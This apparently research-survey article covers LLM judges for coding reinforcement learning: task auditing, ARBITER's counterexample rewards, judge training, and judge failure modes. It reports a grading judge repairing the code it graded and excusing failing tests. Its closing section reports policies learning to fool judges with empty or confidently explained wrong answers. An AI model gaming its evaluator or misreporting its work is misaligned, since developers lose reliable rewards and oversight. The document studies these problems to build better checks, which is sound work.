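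*The Verification Horizon* describes a similar division at Qwen. The team uses tests for software issues, a judge that operates the finished page for websites, and an agentic judge that selects training data for long projects. In all of these examples, the judge mainly replaces tests where they can't measure what the developer wants. The Qwen team also monitors how the policy passes tests on software issues, but it does this to catch cheating, not to correct for narrow tests.

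### Correcting the task instead

The Qwen team uses an agentic judge to filter out flawed software tasks. The judge explores the repository, runs commands and reads the tests, then decides whether the instructions are clear and the tests match them. Some of the flawed tasks referred to private Slack conversations, and others had tests that expected a typo in the output.

On tasks labelled by people, the judge's best F1 score was 94.67 for deciding whether the instructions were clear and 81.19 for deciding whether the tests matched them. No single configuration achieved both. The judge reached 81.19 when it was given worked examples and the reference patch, and its verdict was the majority of three runs. The same configuration scored 90.78 on clarity. To overturn a failure, a judge must decide whether the tests match the instructions, which is the harder of the two questions.

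Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two of three benchmarks. Flawed tasks are more common among those a policy never solves, but Zhang and colleagues found that simply dropping all the never-solved tasks instead would remove the wrong ones. It would discard 40% of the flawed tasks in their training set, but only 4% of the groups on flawed tasks that had any effect on the policy.

They compared the two approaches over three runs each, using sets of 512 tasks and a nine-billion-parameter model. The table shows the share of held-out tasks the models solved.

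| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original tasks, never-solved ones replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |

The audited set did best on both benchmarks, beating the original tasks by 2.4 and 2.7 points. It was the same size as the original set and nearly as difficult, so neither size nor difficulty explains the gain. But only 42 of its 512 tasks had corrected descriptions, so the result mainly supports replacing flawed tasks with sound ones rather than repairing them.

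*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an agentic judge that can also repair a task by rewriting the issue, but it may not rewrite the tests. The judge has a command line and sees the tests and the reference patch. It first checks whether the reference patch fixes the issue. It then checks whether the tests measure what the issue asks for, by writing wrong patches and running the training grader on them. Finally, it checks whether the issue states everything the tests require.

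Of 17,861 tasks, the judge kept 7,500, including 1,233 with rewritten issues. It rejected 5,351 because a plausible but wrong patch earned full reward. Liu and colleagues later strengthened tests in this group instead of discarding all the tasks, and report that both the selection and the stronger tests improved results on held-out tasks. According to Zhang and colleagues, each of those comparisons used single runs.

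Correcting a task has advantages over overruling its tests. The developer examines each task once instead of examining every rollout, and a person can review the change before training starts. The judge also never receives the policy's work, so the policy can't learn to persuade it. But a new description can give away the solution, and many tasks are hard to repair. Zhang and colleagues attempted 588 repairs, accepted 184, and removed the other 404 tasks. An override might make some of those tasks usable, but nobody has tested whether training on them with a judge works better than leaving them out.

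## Training a model to judge code

Whether an override helps depends on how often the judge accepts wrong work and how often it recognises correct work. Developers can improve both rates by training the judge, often with the same reinforcement learning they use on the policy. To do so, they have to decide what to base the judge's own reward on.

The main example here is ARBITER, the judge that researchers at Amazon and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology describe in *Beyond the Verdict*. It judges solutions to competitive programming problems. Each problem's statement defines correct output, and the contest's official tests determine whether a program passes.

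### What ARBITER receives and submits

ARBITER receives the problem statement and one program. It can run Python and shell commands in a sandbox, so it can compile the program, write a slow but simple solver to compare it with, and try thousands of inputs. It ends the examination by submitting:

- a verdict, which is either "accepted" or one of five kinds of failure, such as a wrong answer or a breach of the time limit
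- a diagnosis of the suspected fault in ordinary language
- a short Python program that prints an input on which the judged program should fail

It leaves the last item empty if it accepts the program or thinks the program won't compile.

A separate system then checks the submission. It runs the official tests to get a reference verdict. It also generates the input, confirms that it obeys the problem's limits, and uses it to compare the judged program with a reference solution. ARBITER has no access to the official tests, the reference solution or the programs that check inputs and outputs, and it gets no feedback during the examination on whether its counterexample worked.

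The training set contains 20,000 programs that language models wrote for 6,145 problems. Only 15% of the programs passed the official tests. Another 40% scored 76 to 99 points out of 100, and the researchers included these near misses because they are more likely to contain subtle bugs.

### Why a reward for the verdict alone failed

The simplest reward is 1 for a verdict that matches the official result and 0 otherwise. In a trial run with this reward, ARBITER's training reward rose, but its accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. Average tool calls per rollout fell from 4.9 to below one, and the share of rollouts with no tool calls rose from 45% to over 70%.

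The mix of programs probably explains this. A judge that rejected every program would match 85% of the official results without running any code. A more even mix would make this strategy less successful, but a lucky guess would still receive the same reward as a careful examination.

The final reward for a faulty program therefore depends mostly on evidence:

| What ARBITER does | Reward |
|---|---|
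| Rejects the program | 0.05 |
| Submits an input generator that runs | 0.05 |
| Produces a legal input | 0.10 |
| Breaks the program with that input | 0.75 |
| Names the right kind of failure | 0.05 |

The small rewards give the judge some feedback before it first breaks a program. Correctly accepting a program earns the full 1.00 with no evidence required, because failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists. The diagnosis adds nothing to the reward, but one longer than 1,000 tokens reduces it by 0.05.

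ARBITER receives an extra reward of 0.10 if it breaks a program that the official tests accepted, so it is rewarded more for proving the tests wrong than for agreeing with them. The paper describes two such cases, both involving programs with perfect official scores.

The first program solved a problem about cows playing a version of rock, paper, scissors. After 2,000 random tests turned up no wrong answers, ARBITER examined the program's running time. It found a loop that ran n² times, where n was the size of the largest group of identical cows. It then put all 200,000 cows in one group, so the loop took 40 billion steps and the program exceeded the time limit.

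The second program had to construct an array that satisfied rules about the minimum and maximum of its parts. It used zero to mean that a position had no minimum, although zero was also a legal minimum. ARBITER exposed the bug with a case that required a one-element array whose minimum was zero. The program reported that no solution existed, but the array containing only 0 was a valid solution.

Training also made examinations longer. Without a limit, the median response grew from 22,600 to 29,500 tokens over 50 training steps, and the share of rollouts that the system aborted rose from 13.6% to 26.6%, nearly all because they ran out of time. The researchers therefore penalised unusually long successful rollouts on programs where success was common. When they left this penalty on throughout, the judge eventually examined programs less thoroughly and found fewer counterexamples, so they switched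 it on and off during training.

### What tools and training each added

The researchers tested ARBITER on two benchmarks. USACO-Judge has 900 programs, a third of them correct, for problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad contests. UOJ-Bench has 1,525 submissions to an online judging site, all of them faulty. Of these, 1,046 are hard cases, which had passed the site's standard tests before another user found an input that made them fail.

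All three rows below use the same base model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Counterexample success is the share of faulty programs on both benchmarks for which the judge found a legal input that makes the program fail.

| Judge | Counterexample success | Faulty programs rejected, UOJ-Bench hard | Verdict accuracy, USACO-Judge hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call, no tools | 16.10% | 87.57% | 64.55% |
| Tools, no training | 40.61% | 67.43% | 65.34% |
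| Tools and training | 62.67% | 83.40% | 84.50% |

Tools alone more than doubled the judge's success rate at finding counterexamples but lowered the share of faulty programs it rejected, including on the easy UOJ-Bench cases, where that share fell from 86.85% to 71.82%. Part of the reason is that the judge without tools rejected too many programs. On the hard USACO-Judge problems, it accepted only 25% of the correct programs, compared with 61% once it had tools. UOJ-Bench contains no correct programs, so rejecting too many doesn't lower a judge's score there.

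Training made the judge attempt counterexamples more often and succeed at a higher rate. On the hard USACO-Judge problems, it submitted an input generator for 92% of faulty programs, up from 70%. When it produced a legal input, that input broke the program 87% of the time, up from 73%.

Some larger models did better without tools or special training. In a single call, GPT-5.5 broke 81.51% of the faulty programs and Claude Opus 4.8 broke 75.69%. But GPT-5.5's output cost about $0.29 per program, about 65 times as much as ARBITER's. This matters in reinforcement learning because a judge may have to examine many thousands of rollouts.

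Three competitive programmers also reviewed 400 of ARBITER's diagnoses and found 83% of them correct. Of the 65 incorrect ones, 37 reported a bug in a program with full marks but included no valid counterexample. Among the programs that compiled and that ARBITER reported breaking, its input made the program fail for 71.6% of the correct diagnoses and 10.3% of the incorrect or vacuous ones. This supports requiring a working counterexample before a judge may overturn a pass.

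The researchers used ARBITER to choose between finished programs and to guide revisions, but not to reward a policy during training. They tested it on OJBench, a set of contest problems, where it chose among 64 programs per problem. 43.6% of its choices were correct, compared with 28.9% for random choice and 50.0% for perfect choice.

### Penalising false acceptance

ARBITER's reward encourages it to accept doubtful programs. Suppose the judge has found no counterexample and the program has probability p of being correct. Accepting the program gives an expected reward of p. If rejecting a correct program earns nothing, rejecting gives an expected reward of at most about 0.20(1 − p), since the judge can't get the 0.75 reward for breaking the program. Accepting gives the higher expected reward whenever p is above one in six, so the judge does best by accepting many programs that are probably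 wrong.

The researchers tried subtracting 0.5 for each false acceptance, which by the same reasoning raises the threshold to about 41%. The table shows the results on the hard USACO-Judge problems at an early stage of training. Precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct, and recall is the share of correct programs that the judge accepts. The last column can be calculated from precision, recall and the benchmark's mix of correct and incorrect programs.

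| Penalty | Precision | Recall | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.78% | 76.67% | 11.0% |
| 0.5 | 80.98% | 62.86% | 7.4% |

The researchers left the penalty out of the final version because a judge that rejects correct programs is also a problem when choosing between candidates. A developer who wants to overrule test failures might prefer to keep it. With these error rates, using the judge without the penalty to overrule failures reduces total errors if more than 12.5% of the failed programs are correct. For the judge with the penalty, the threshold is 10.5%.

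The final ARBITER accepted 67% of correct programs and about 7% of wrong ones on hard problems, and 85% of correct programs and about 1% of wrong ones on easy problems. To keep false rewards out of 95% of groups in which all eight rollouts are wrong, it would have to accept no more than 0.6% of wrong programs, and even its rate on easy problems is about twice that.

### Other ways to train a judge

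Giving tools to an untrained judge can also lower its accuracy. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained TIR-Judge to run Python up to three times before it decides. When rating one answer at a time on CodeJudgeBench, which tests judges on coding tasks, their base model Qwen3-8B scored 54.9% without tools and 45.9% with them. After training, two versions of the judge scored 60.8% and 61.9%.

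TIR-Judge learned from about 26,000 comparisons between better and worse answers, on subjects that included code, mathematics and safety. Its reward is

R = C × (0.1 + 0.9E)

where C is 1 if the judge prefers the right answer, and E is 1 if its code runs without errors and its output follows the rules. A right choice accompanied by broken code therefore earns only 0.1. TIR-Judge can still earn the full reward with code that runs but proves nothing, whereas ARBITER earns most of its reward for rejecting a faulty program only by breaking it. TIR-Judge also learns to rank answers, but an override requires knowing whether a particular answer is correct. The better of two patches may still be wrong.

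Xu and colleagues proposed a judge called Patch Reasoner after counting how few GitHub issues come with tests. It reads an issue and four patches, compares the patches, and gives a verdict on each, without exploring the repository or running anything. Its reward is the share of the four that it classifies correctly. The base model classified 55.9% of patches correctly when given them one at a time and 61.9% when given them in groups. Training raised the accuracy on groups to 72.2%, about the same as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training on single patches was unstable.

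Patch Reasoner judges a patch in less than a second, while running the tests takes about 50 seconds. After training with Patch Reasoner as its only reward, a simple coding agent solved 26.2% of SWE-bench Verified, 10 percentage points more than before. However, Patch Reasoner's verdict on a patch may depend on the other patches in the group.

*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) tested which parts of such training matter. It trained judges of three sizes to pick the one correct program out of two to five without running any of them, then removed one part of the training at a time. The table shows the average share of correct choices across four test sets.

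| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 44.4% | 65.1% | 80.5% |
| No long reasoning before the answer | 35.4% | 50.1% | 54.3% |
| Fixed examples instead of the judge's own new attempts | 21.1% | 55.9% | 73.9% |
| Only the judge's correct attempts | 32.3% | 52.7% | 67.2% |

Learning from its own new attempts mattered most for the smallest judge, which rarely got anything right at first, while long reasoning mattered most for the largest. Part of the effect of long reasoning came from the full recipe's token limit, which was four times as high. With equal limits, the 14-billion-parameter judge scored 62.7% with the longer style of reasoning and 54.3% without it.

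The judges trained only on easy comparisons, in which the wrong programs failed at least half their tests. When the wrong programs passed 70–90% of the tests, the largest judge's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 66.8%. A developer who needs a judge for these harder comparisons should therefore probably train it on them, as ARBITER did.

### Teaching a model to write the evidence

A judge of repository patches often has to write its own tests, and *ExecCritic* trains a model to do this. The test-writing agent sees the issue and the old code but no attempted fix. A separate repair agent then uses the finished test to revise its patch but can't change the test.

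The test-writing agent gets no reward unless its test fails on the old code and passes with the reference patch. A test that meets both conditions earns 0.2. It can earn more by correctly classifying up to eight other patches, which the official tests have already labelled as correct or wrong. This is scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct patches that pass and the share of wrong ones that fail. A score of at least 0.8 earns 0.5, and a perfect score earns 1.0.

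At first, 22.2% of the agent's tests failed on the old code and passed with the reference patch. Imitating 5,000 examples from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, raised this to 39.6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 62.2%. Doubling the number of examples didn't help. Reinforcement learning without the examples made little progress, probably because the agent produced too few valid tests to learn from.

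Whether the generated tests helped depended on their quality. The untrained repair agent solved 61.2% of SWE-bench Verified with no generated tests, 57.3% with tests from the untrained test writer and 64.1% with tests from the trained one. A judge that bases an override on a bad test could do similar damage. Test-writing skill also transferred unevenly to other languages after training on Python alone, with a success rate of 66.7% for Rust but 2.4% for Java.

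### Labels that come from the tests

Several of these judges learned from the kind of test results that a developer might want them to overrule. Patch Reasoner's labels are the test results of 14,628 patches for SWE-Gym tasks. Zeng and colleagues, whose judge explores repositories without running code, also took labels from SWE-Gym. They had a stronger model examine patches and kept only the examinations whose verdict matched the tests. They therefore discarded any example in which that model correctly accepted a patch that a narrow test had rejected.

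Zhang and colleagues found that 55% of the SWE-Gym tasks they judged had a test that rejects correct fixes. The share of wrong labels is lower, because many patches for those tasks are in fact wrong or happen to pass the test. Still, a judge that reproduced every SWE-Gym label would never disagree with the tests, so it could never correct them.

A judge may fail to learn some of the tests' mistakes, which can help it. Patch Reasoner isn't given the reference patch, so it often can't infer which function name a narrow test requires, and many of the wrong labels may act as random noise in its training. Zeng and colleagues' judge is given the reference patch, so it could learn that patches without the same names tend to fail.

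When Zeng and colleagues used their judge instead of tests as the reward, the policy solved 62.0% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 62.4% for a policy trained on test results. This shows that the judge can replace tests where none exist. Because the benchmark also grades the policy by tests, the result is not evidence that the judge can correct errors in tests.

The test-writing agent in *ExecCritic* faces the same problem. Suppose the official tests reject four patches, one of which is correct. A sound new test would accept that patch and all the officially correct ones, and reject the other three. Its balanced accuracy would be (1 + 0.75)/2 = 0.875, so it would earn a reward of 0.5. A test that repeated the official mistake would earn 1.0.

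ARBITER's training partly avoids this problem. It rewards a valid counterexample even when the counterexample contradicts the official tests, so the judge can learn to overturn a pass. But the judge gets no credit for accepting a correct program that the official tests reject. This gap matters less in programming contests, where correct programs rarely depend on unstated names or wording. On repository tasks, narrow tests make it serious, because the judge would learn not to overturn the failures that most need correcting.

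A developer can look for better labels by choosing problems with more accurate tests. Venkatkrishna and colleagues kept only problems whose tests correctly classified more than 90% of the good and the bad programs in a pool of human submissions. Contest sites have such pools, but a typical GitHub issue has only one accepted fix.

For repository tasks, Zhang and colleagues' audit may be more useful because they released the evidence for each verdict, including alternative fixes that the tests reject. On 810 tasks, a Claude-based agent and a GPT-based agent each wrote such a fix, and both fixes failed the same test. Labels from tests leave out such fixes. A judge trained on these examples could still learn the models' mistakes about which fixes are reasonable.

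Formal proofs provide another source. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), an agent writes a small program that captures the behaviour an issue asks for, and a proof that a checker can confirm. The agent also submits a patch to the repository, but the proof doesn't cover the patch, which the researchers still grade with SWE-bench's tests.

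## Mistakes an agentic judge makes

An agentic judge can reach the wrong verdict even when it has all the tools it needs and no policy has learned to exploit it. *The Verification Horizon* gives the most detailed account of such mistakes. Besides the judge that filters flawed tasks, the Qwen team built one that grades whole repositories. They recorded its mistakes and how each change to its instructions affected its accuracy.

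### Grading a whole repository

The team tested this judge on tasks from *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of 104 Python libraries that coding agents have to write from specifications averaging about 18,800 tokens. An agent starts with an empty folder and never sees the original code or tests. Its score is the share of the original project's tests that its code passes. The best agents scored about 40% in December 2025. By November 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 75.3%, according to *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026).

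These tests should be fairer to unfamiliar solutions than tests from a pull request are. The specification writers used a script to list every function and class in the original project, then described each one with its exact name and inputs, so agents know the names that the tests use. A senior engineer also studied the tests that early agents failed and corrected the specification where it had caused the failure.

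The Qwen team's judge turns the specification into a checklist of requirements and checks the code against each one. It reports the share of requirements that pass and an overall score, which can give more weight to the important ones. A repository passes if its overall score is 8 or more.

To check the judge, the team collected repositories written by several models and kept up to four per task, chosen to have widely different test scores. They then compared the judge's overall scores with the test scores, using three main measures:

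- *Best-of-N accuracy* is the share of tasks on which the judge gives its highest score to the repository that does best on the tests. With four candidates, a random choice would be right 25% of the time.
- *Regret* is the difference in test score between the best candidate and the judge's choice, averaged over all tasks.
- *Kendall's τ* measures how well the judge ranks pairs of repositories for the same task. A pair counts as +1 if the judge and the tests agree on which is better, −1 if they disagree, and 0 if the judge scores them equally. τ is the average.

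### What the judge did wrong

The original instructions told the judge to write the checklist, verify each item by reviewing the code, and report its scores. The team revised these instructions five times, using Qwen-Plus as the judge model throughout.

| Version | What the revision added or addressed | Best-of-N accuracy | Regret | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | Reading code without running it | 57.9% | 0.086 | 0.379 |
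| v2 | Never testing the whole program | 63.9% | 0.088 | 0.420 |
| v3 | Repairing the code, reusing its tests, excusing failures | 62.4% | 0.081 | 0.440 |
| v4 | Reading too much code | 67.4% | 0.089 | 0.473 |
| v5 | More prohibitions and procedures | 59.6% | 0.098 | 0.471 |

At first, the judge often read the code without running anything. When it did write tests, they were too few or too simple to find real bugs, so it passed code that looked plausible but didn't work. The team's results start with version 1, which addressed this, so they don't show how much running the code helped.

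Other judges that can run code don't always do so either. In *SWE-Cycle*, Guan, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a judge for agents that set up a project, fix an issue and write tests for the fix. The judge reviewed the code changes in every examination but ran tests in only 45.7%. It still matched human verdicts on 96.9% of these tasks, so skipping the tests was evidently often harmless.

Even when the Qwen judge ran tests, it mostly tested individual functions. A repository can pass such tests and still be unusable, for example because an import fails or two required packages conflict. Version 2 addressed the lack of end-to-end checks. Best-of-N accuracy rose by six points, and the correlation between the checklist score and the test score rose from 0.50 to 0.62.

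Version 3 dealt with three ways the judge overstepped its role. It sometimes fixed bugs in the repository before grading it, so it was partly grading its own work. It sometimes ran the repository's existing tests instead of writing its own. The agent being graded had written those tests, so they could share the agent's misunderstandings. The judge also excused failing tests by arguing that the code's different behaviour was acceptable.

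A developer can guard against a judge's repairs to the code it is grading without relying on instructions. *CWE-bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can fix security flaws, gives each judge its own copy of the patched repository, so one judge's edits can't affect another's examination. A training program could also rerun the judge's decisive tests on a clean copy that doesn't contain its repairs.

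The judge also read large parts of the codebase when it needed only the entry points and function signatures. This used up its context, the limited amount of text a model can process at once, and distracted it from the relevant code. Version 4 addressed this and had the highest best-of-N accuracy, 67.4%.

The team then added long lists of forbidden commands and more procedural rules. Accuracy fell to 59.6%, and regret was the highest of any version. They concluded that the model could not handle so many instructions. A stronger model might do better, but they compared models only with v4.

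The differences between versions are small for a set of this size. With 104 tasks, one percentage point is about one task, so v4's lead over v1 is roughly ten tasks. When the team later compared judge models, Qwen 3.6 Plus, apparently the same model, scored 62.6% with v4 instead of the earlier 67.4%. That gap is larger than the one between v2 and v4. The steady rise in τ is better evidence of improvement because τ uses every pair of repositories. Regret hardly changed between v1 and v4, so although v4 chose wrongly less often, its wrong choices were worse on average.

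The judge's scores also differed between the two sets of v4 results, with 68 repositories scoring 8 or more in the first and 133 in the second. Part of the difference may come from how many examinations produced a usable report. Still, a rule that permits an override at a fixed score could behave very differently between runs, even if the judge ranks repositories equally well in both.

The team relies on the overall score because, they say, it tracks the tests consistently better than the checklist score. Their figures support this for v4 and v5, but the checklist score tracked the tests better in the first three versions.

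### When excusing a failure is justified

An unjustified excuse looks much like a legitimate override, because in both cases the judge sees a failing test and decides that the code is right anyway. Forbidding such decisions made sense on NL2Repo, where the specification describes names and behaviour in detail and a repository that departs from it is usually wrong. On a GitHub issue, the same rule would stop the judge from accepting a correct pylint patch that lacks `get_annotation`, a function not named in the issue.

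The results for v3 don't show how much harm the excuses did, because that revision addressed three problems at once. The results were also mixed, since τ and regret improved but best-of-N accuracy fell by 1.5 points. A judge that stops disputing failures will also tend to agree with the tests more often, whether or not the tests are right.

To tell a faulty test from faulty code, the judge needs evidence that the failing test checks for something the task doesn't require, and that the code does what the task does require. The judge has to run the code to establish the second point.

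Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *UserSWE*, built such evidence into a benchmark where coding agents fix bugs in conversation with a simulated user. When a test fails, the judge may ask for an "equivalent pass", but it must submit a rewritten test. The request then has to clear three checks:

1. The rewritten test passes on the agent's code, and the tests of existing behaviour still pass.
2. The rewritten test fails on the old code.
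3. A second model, from a different family, agrees that the rewritten test still requires the requested behaviour.

If any check fails, the original failure stands. In one case, a test called `estimate_battery_level_percentage` with a voltage of 3811 and expected 50, but the agent had named its equivalent function `voltage_to_percent`. The rewritten test kept every input and expected output, but found the function by its signature instead of its name. The new test passed on the agent's code and failed on the old code, and the reviewing model approved it.

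Of the judges' 127 requests, 65 (51.2%) succeeded. Of the 62 refused, 47 failed the first check because the agent's code failed even the rewritten test or had broken something else. In another six, the rewritten test also passed on the old code, so it didn't test the fix. Running code therefore caught 53 unjustified requests that might have succeeded if the judge's approval had been enough.

The reviewing model rejected the other nine because the rewritten test dropped behaviour that the issue required. These excuses are the hardest to catch because the new test distinguishes the old code from the new, and someone has to read the issue to notice that the test checks for less than the user requested.

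That last check is still a model's opinion, and it can depend heavily on which model does the reviewing. As a reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote 62.4% of Claude Opus 5's decisions, while Claude Opus 5 rewrote 25.4% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. These figures cover all the judge's decisions, including what the simulated user should say next. But 70% of GPT-5.6 Sol's objections concerned claims without adequate evidence from tests or commands, so the choice of reviewer could well affect which overrides succeed.

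### New tests that don't work

A test that a judge writes to support its verdict can also be wrong, as Rajan found when strengthening the weak tests of 11 tasks. In the first attempt, the judge approved new tests for 10 of them without running the tests. Its verdicts were majority votes over three answers from the same model.

Rajan then ran eight of the 24 tests the judge had approved, and only one worked as intended. Six failed on the reference patch, and the project's test runner couldn't load the other. One of the six supplied the same argument to a function twice, which Python doesn't allow. Another used a class name that the test file hadn't imported. The judge correctly identified what the tests were meant to check, but missed that they wouldn't run properly or expected the wrong result.

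In the second attempt, Rajan removed the tests that failed on the reference patch before the judge saw them. The failure rate of 65 in 105 therefore reflects the model that wrote the tests, not the judge. The check on the eight approved tests is more direct evidence about the judge, though the sample is very small.

Most of the success came from retrying when tests were rejected. Without retries, only 3 of the 11 tasks would have ended up with adequate tests, instead of 9. Using three votes instead of one raised the number only from 8 to 9. Checking the tests first also reduced the whole procedure's model fees from $5.57 to $3.60.

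A judge could use the same safeguard before overturning a pass. If its new test rejects the reference patch as well as the policy's patch, the test is probably at fault. The judge would need the reference patch for this, and having it can also change how strictly the judge scores. When Guan and colleagues withheld the reference patch, their judge's scores from reading the code rose by 18.4 percentage points. They attribute the rise to inflated scoring, although a judge without the reference may also be less likely to penalise a correct solution for differing from it.

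### Different judge models and missing reports

The Qwen team also ran the v4 instructions with four judge models. The last column gives the average share of tests passed by the repositories that each judge scored 8 or higher, with the number of those repositories in brackets.

| Judge model | Best-of-N accuracy | Regret | τ | Test score of accepted repositories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.4% | 0.052 | 0.579 | 61.5% (139) |
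| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 67.3% | 0.054 | 0.553 | 59.5% (129) |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 62.6% | 0.080 | 0.493 | 61.0% (133) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% | 0.087 | 0.420 | 61.1% (118) |

Claude Opus 4.7 was also the most consistent across repeated tests. Qwen 3.7 Plus sometimes matched Opus's best-of-N accuracy, but its results varied by about 10 points in either direction, so a single run could make it look better than Opus or worse than Qwen 3.6 Plus. In training, a judge this inconsistent could give the same code different rewards. Averaging several examinations would help, but each one takes time and money.

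The results leave out some examinations because they ended without a report that the team's software could read. This could make a judge look more accurate than it is if it tends to produce unreadable reports, or none, on large or badly broken repositories, which may be the hardest to grade.

During training, every rollout needs a reward or an explicit decision to skip it. Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct and the judge grades all eight correctly, but its report on one of the correct rollouts is unreadable. If the training program counts the missing verdict as 0, that rollout's advantage under GRPO falls from +1 to −0.77. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* used a similar rule, but had only one unreadable verdict among 8,743 cases. When the judge's role is to overrule tests, the training program can keep the test result if a verdict is missing. Wu and colleagues do much the same, leaving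 the original failure in place if the reviewing model is unavailable.

### Why reinforcement learning needs better rankings

A judge can be good at selecting training data and still give poor rewards. A judge that filters a large collection of finished repositories mainly has to keep the bad ones out. How it ranks the accepted ones doesn't matter, and losing some good ones does little harm if plenty remain. In reinforcement learning, however, every score affects the update.

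Suppose that two judges score the same four rollouts, and GRPO turns the scores into advantages.

| Tests passed | Judge A's score | Advantage | Judge B's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | −1.18 | 7 | +0.17 |
| 40% | 6 | −0.51 | 6 | −0.51 |
| 60% | 7 | +0.17 | 5 | −1.18 |
| 80% | 9 | +1.52 | 9 | +1.52 |

Both judges pick the best rollout, and a filter with a threshold of 8 would keep only that one. But τ is 1 for judge A and 0 for judge B. Training with judge B would push the policy slightly towards the worst rollout and strongly away from the second best.

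The scores also have to be spread out. If a strict judge gives all four rollouts a 3, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them, even if the judge is right that none of them is good enough.

The team's results show that a judge can be better at ranking repositories without being better at choosing which to accept. Qwen 3.7 Plus ranked repositories much better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, yet the repositories it accepted had slightly lower test scores. An override gives a verdict of only 0 or 1, so it depends on how often the judge accepts correct work and how often it accepts incorrect work. Neither τ nor best-of-N accuracy measures those rates.

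The team tested the judge as a filter for training data. Qwen 3.6 Turbo scored 23.5 after training on the 9,139 attempts at writing repositories that the judge had scored 8 or higher, 21.6 after training on a random selection of the same size, and 24.8 after training on all 19,050 attempts. The 1.9-point gain from filtering is hard to separate from noise, since the score of the model trained on all the attempts fell by 2.0 points between two checkpoints before rising again. The team bases its case for better rankings in reinforcement learning on the reasoning above, not on a reinforcement learning run with this judge.

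### Scoring a judge against the tests

All these measures treat the test score as the right answer, so they count a valid override as a mistake. In the earlier example of 1,000 rollouts, the tests were wrong about 89. A perfect judge would agree with the tests 91% of the time, whereas a judge that copied every test result would score 100%. If narrow tests rejected 75% of the correct rollouts, the perfect judge's agreement would fall to 76%. A developer who chose a judge's instructions by its agreement with the tests could end up with a judge that rarely corrects them.

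This matters less for NL2Repo, because its specifications cover most of what the tests require. On other tasks, when the judge and the grading script disagree, people can decide which is right. Guan and colleagues did this for 371 disagreements, and people sided with their judge in 98.6% of them. Scoring the judge by its agreement with the scripts would have counted it wrong in all 371. Only 93 of the cases concerned fixes to code. Among these, people sided with the judge in 94.6%, with the script in 2.2%, and with neither in the rest. But reviewing disagreements can't reveal mistakes that the judge and the scripts share.

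Without such a review, it is hard to tell whether a judge's apparent errors are real. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* compared judges' verdicts with test results for 35 agents on 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks. It found that a judge can be very accurate on patches that pass the tests and still accept many that fail. The judge may be right to accept some of those failing patches, but the test results can't show how many.

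The judges' error rates also depended on which agent wrote the patch, even when the task and the test result were the same. A judge that does well on one model's patches may therefore do worse on another's, and its accuracy may change during training as the policy changes.

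## How the model in training exploits its judge

A judge can become less accurate during training even if nobody changes it, because the policy produces more of whatever earns a reward. If the judge overrates some kind of wrong patch, that kind becomes more common, and the judge makes more mistakes than it did when its developer tested it on ordinary work.

### How a small error rate grows

Suppose a judge accepts 2% of ordinary wrong patches, but 80% of wrong patches that come with a confident explanation of why the fix is complete. If 1% of wrong patches include such an explanation, the judge accepts 2.8% of wrong patches, and a test on a few hundred patches could easily miss the weakness. If training raises that share to 50%, the judge accepts 41% of wrong patches.

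*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, sets an extra requirement for a verifier used as a reward. Besides being accurate on average, it must have no region of wrongly scored inputs that a search can reach.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured how far error rates rise. Small policies learned to solve school mathematics problems, with a fixed language model as the judge and only source of reward. The judge saw the problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer. The table shows results for a policy with 0.5 billion parameters.

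| Judge's parameters | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Policy's accuracy at the start | Policy's accuracy after 150 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |
| 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |

The largest judge held up best, but it still ended up accepting almost half of the wrong answers. One wrong answer it accepted, from a larger policy, was correct until the last line, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

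When Wang instead rewarded the 0.5-billion-parameter policy for correct answers, its accuracy after 150 updates was 32%. The judge therefore caused the fall to 9%, but not necessarily the lack of improvement in the last row. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 percentage points when rewarded for correct answers, but showed no net change when trained with the largest judge.

### Which flaw the policy finds first

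A policy can learn to exploit a flaw only if it sometimes produces the kind of answer that the judge overrates. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = N × p × f

With 256 responses per update, a pattern that appears in 2% of them and that the judge wrongly accepts 60% of the time earns about three rewards per update. A pattern that the judge wrongly accepts 95% of the time but that appears in only 0.1% of responses earns about one reward every four updates. The policy will probably exploit the first pattern, even though the second exposes a worse flaw in the judge.

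Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with 14 kinds of empty answer, such as a stray symbol or a stock opening phrase with no solution after it. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of their 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, but in only six was this also the pattern that fooled the judge most often.

A more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. One judge was right 97.9% of the time on a standard test, but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model its developers built it from was right 93.3% of the time, and policies exploited it in one run out of three. The more accurate judge happened to accept more of the empty answers the policies produced.

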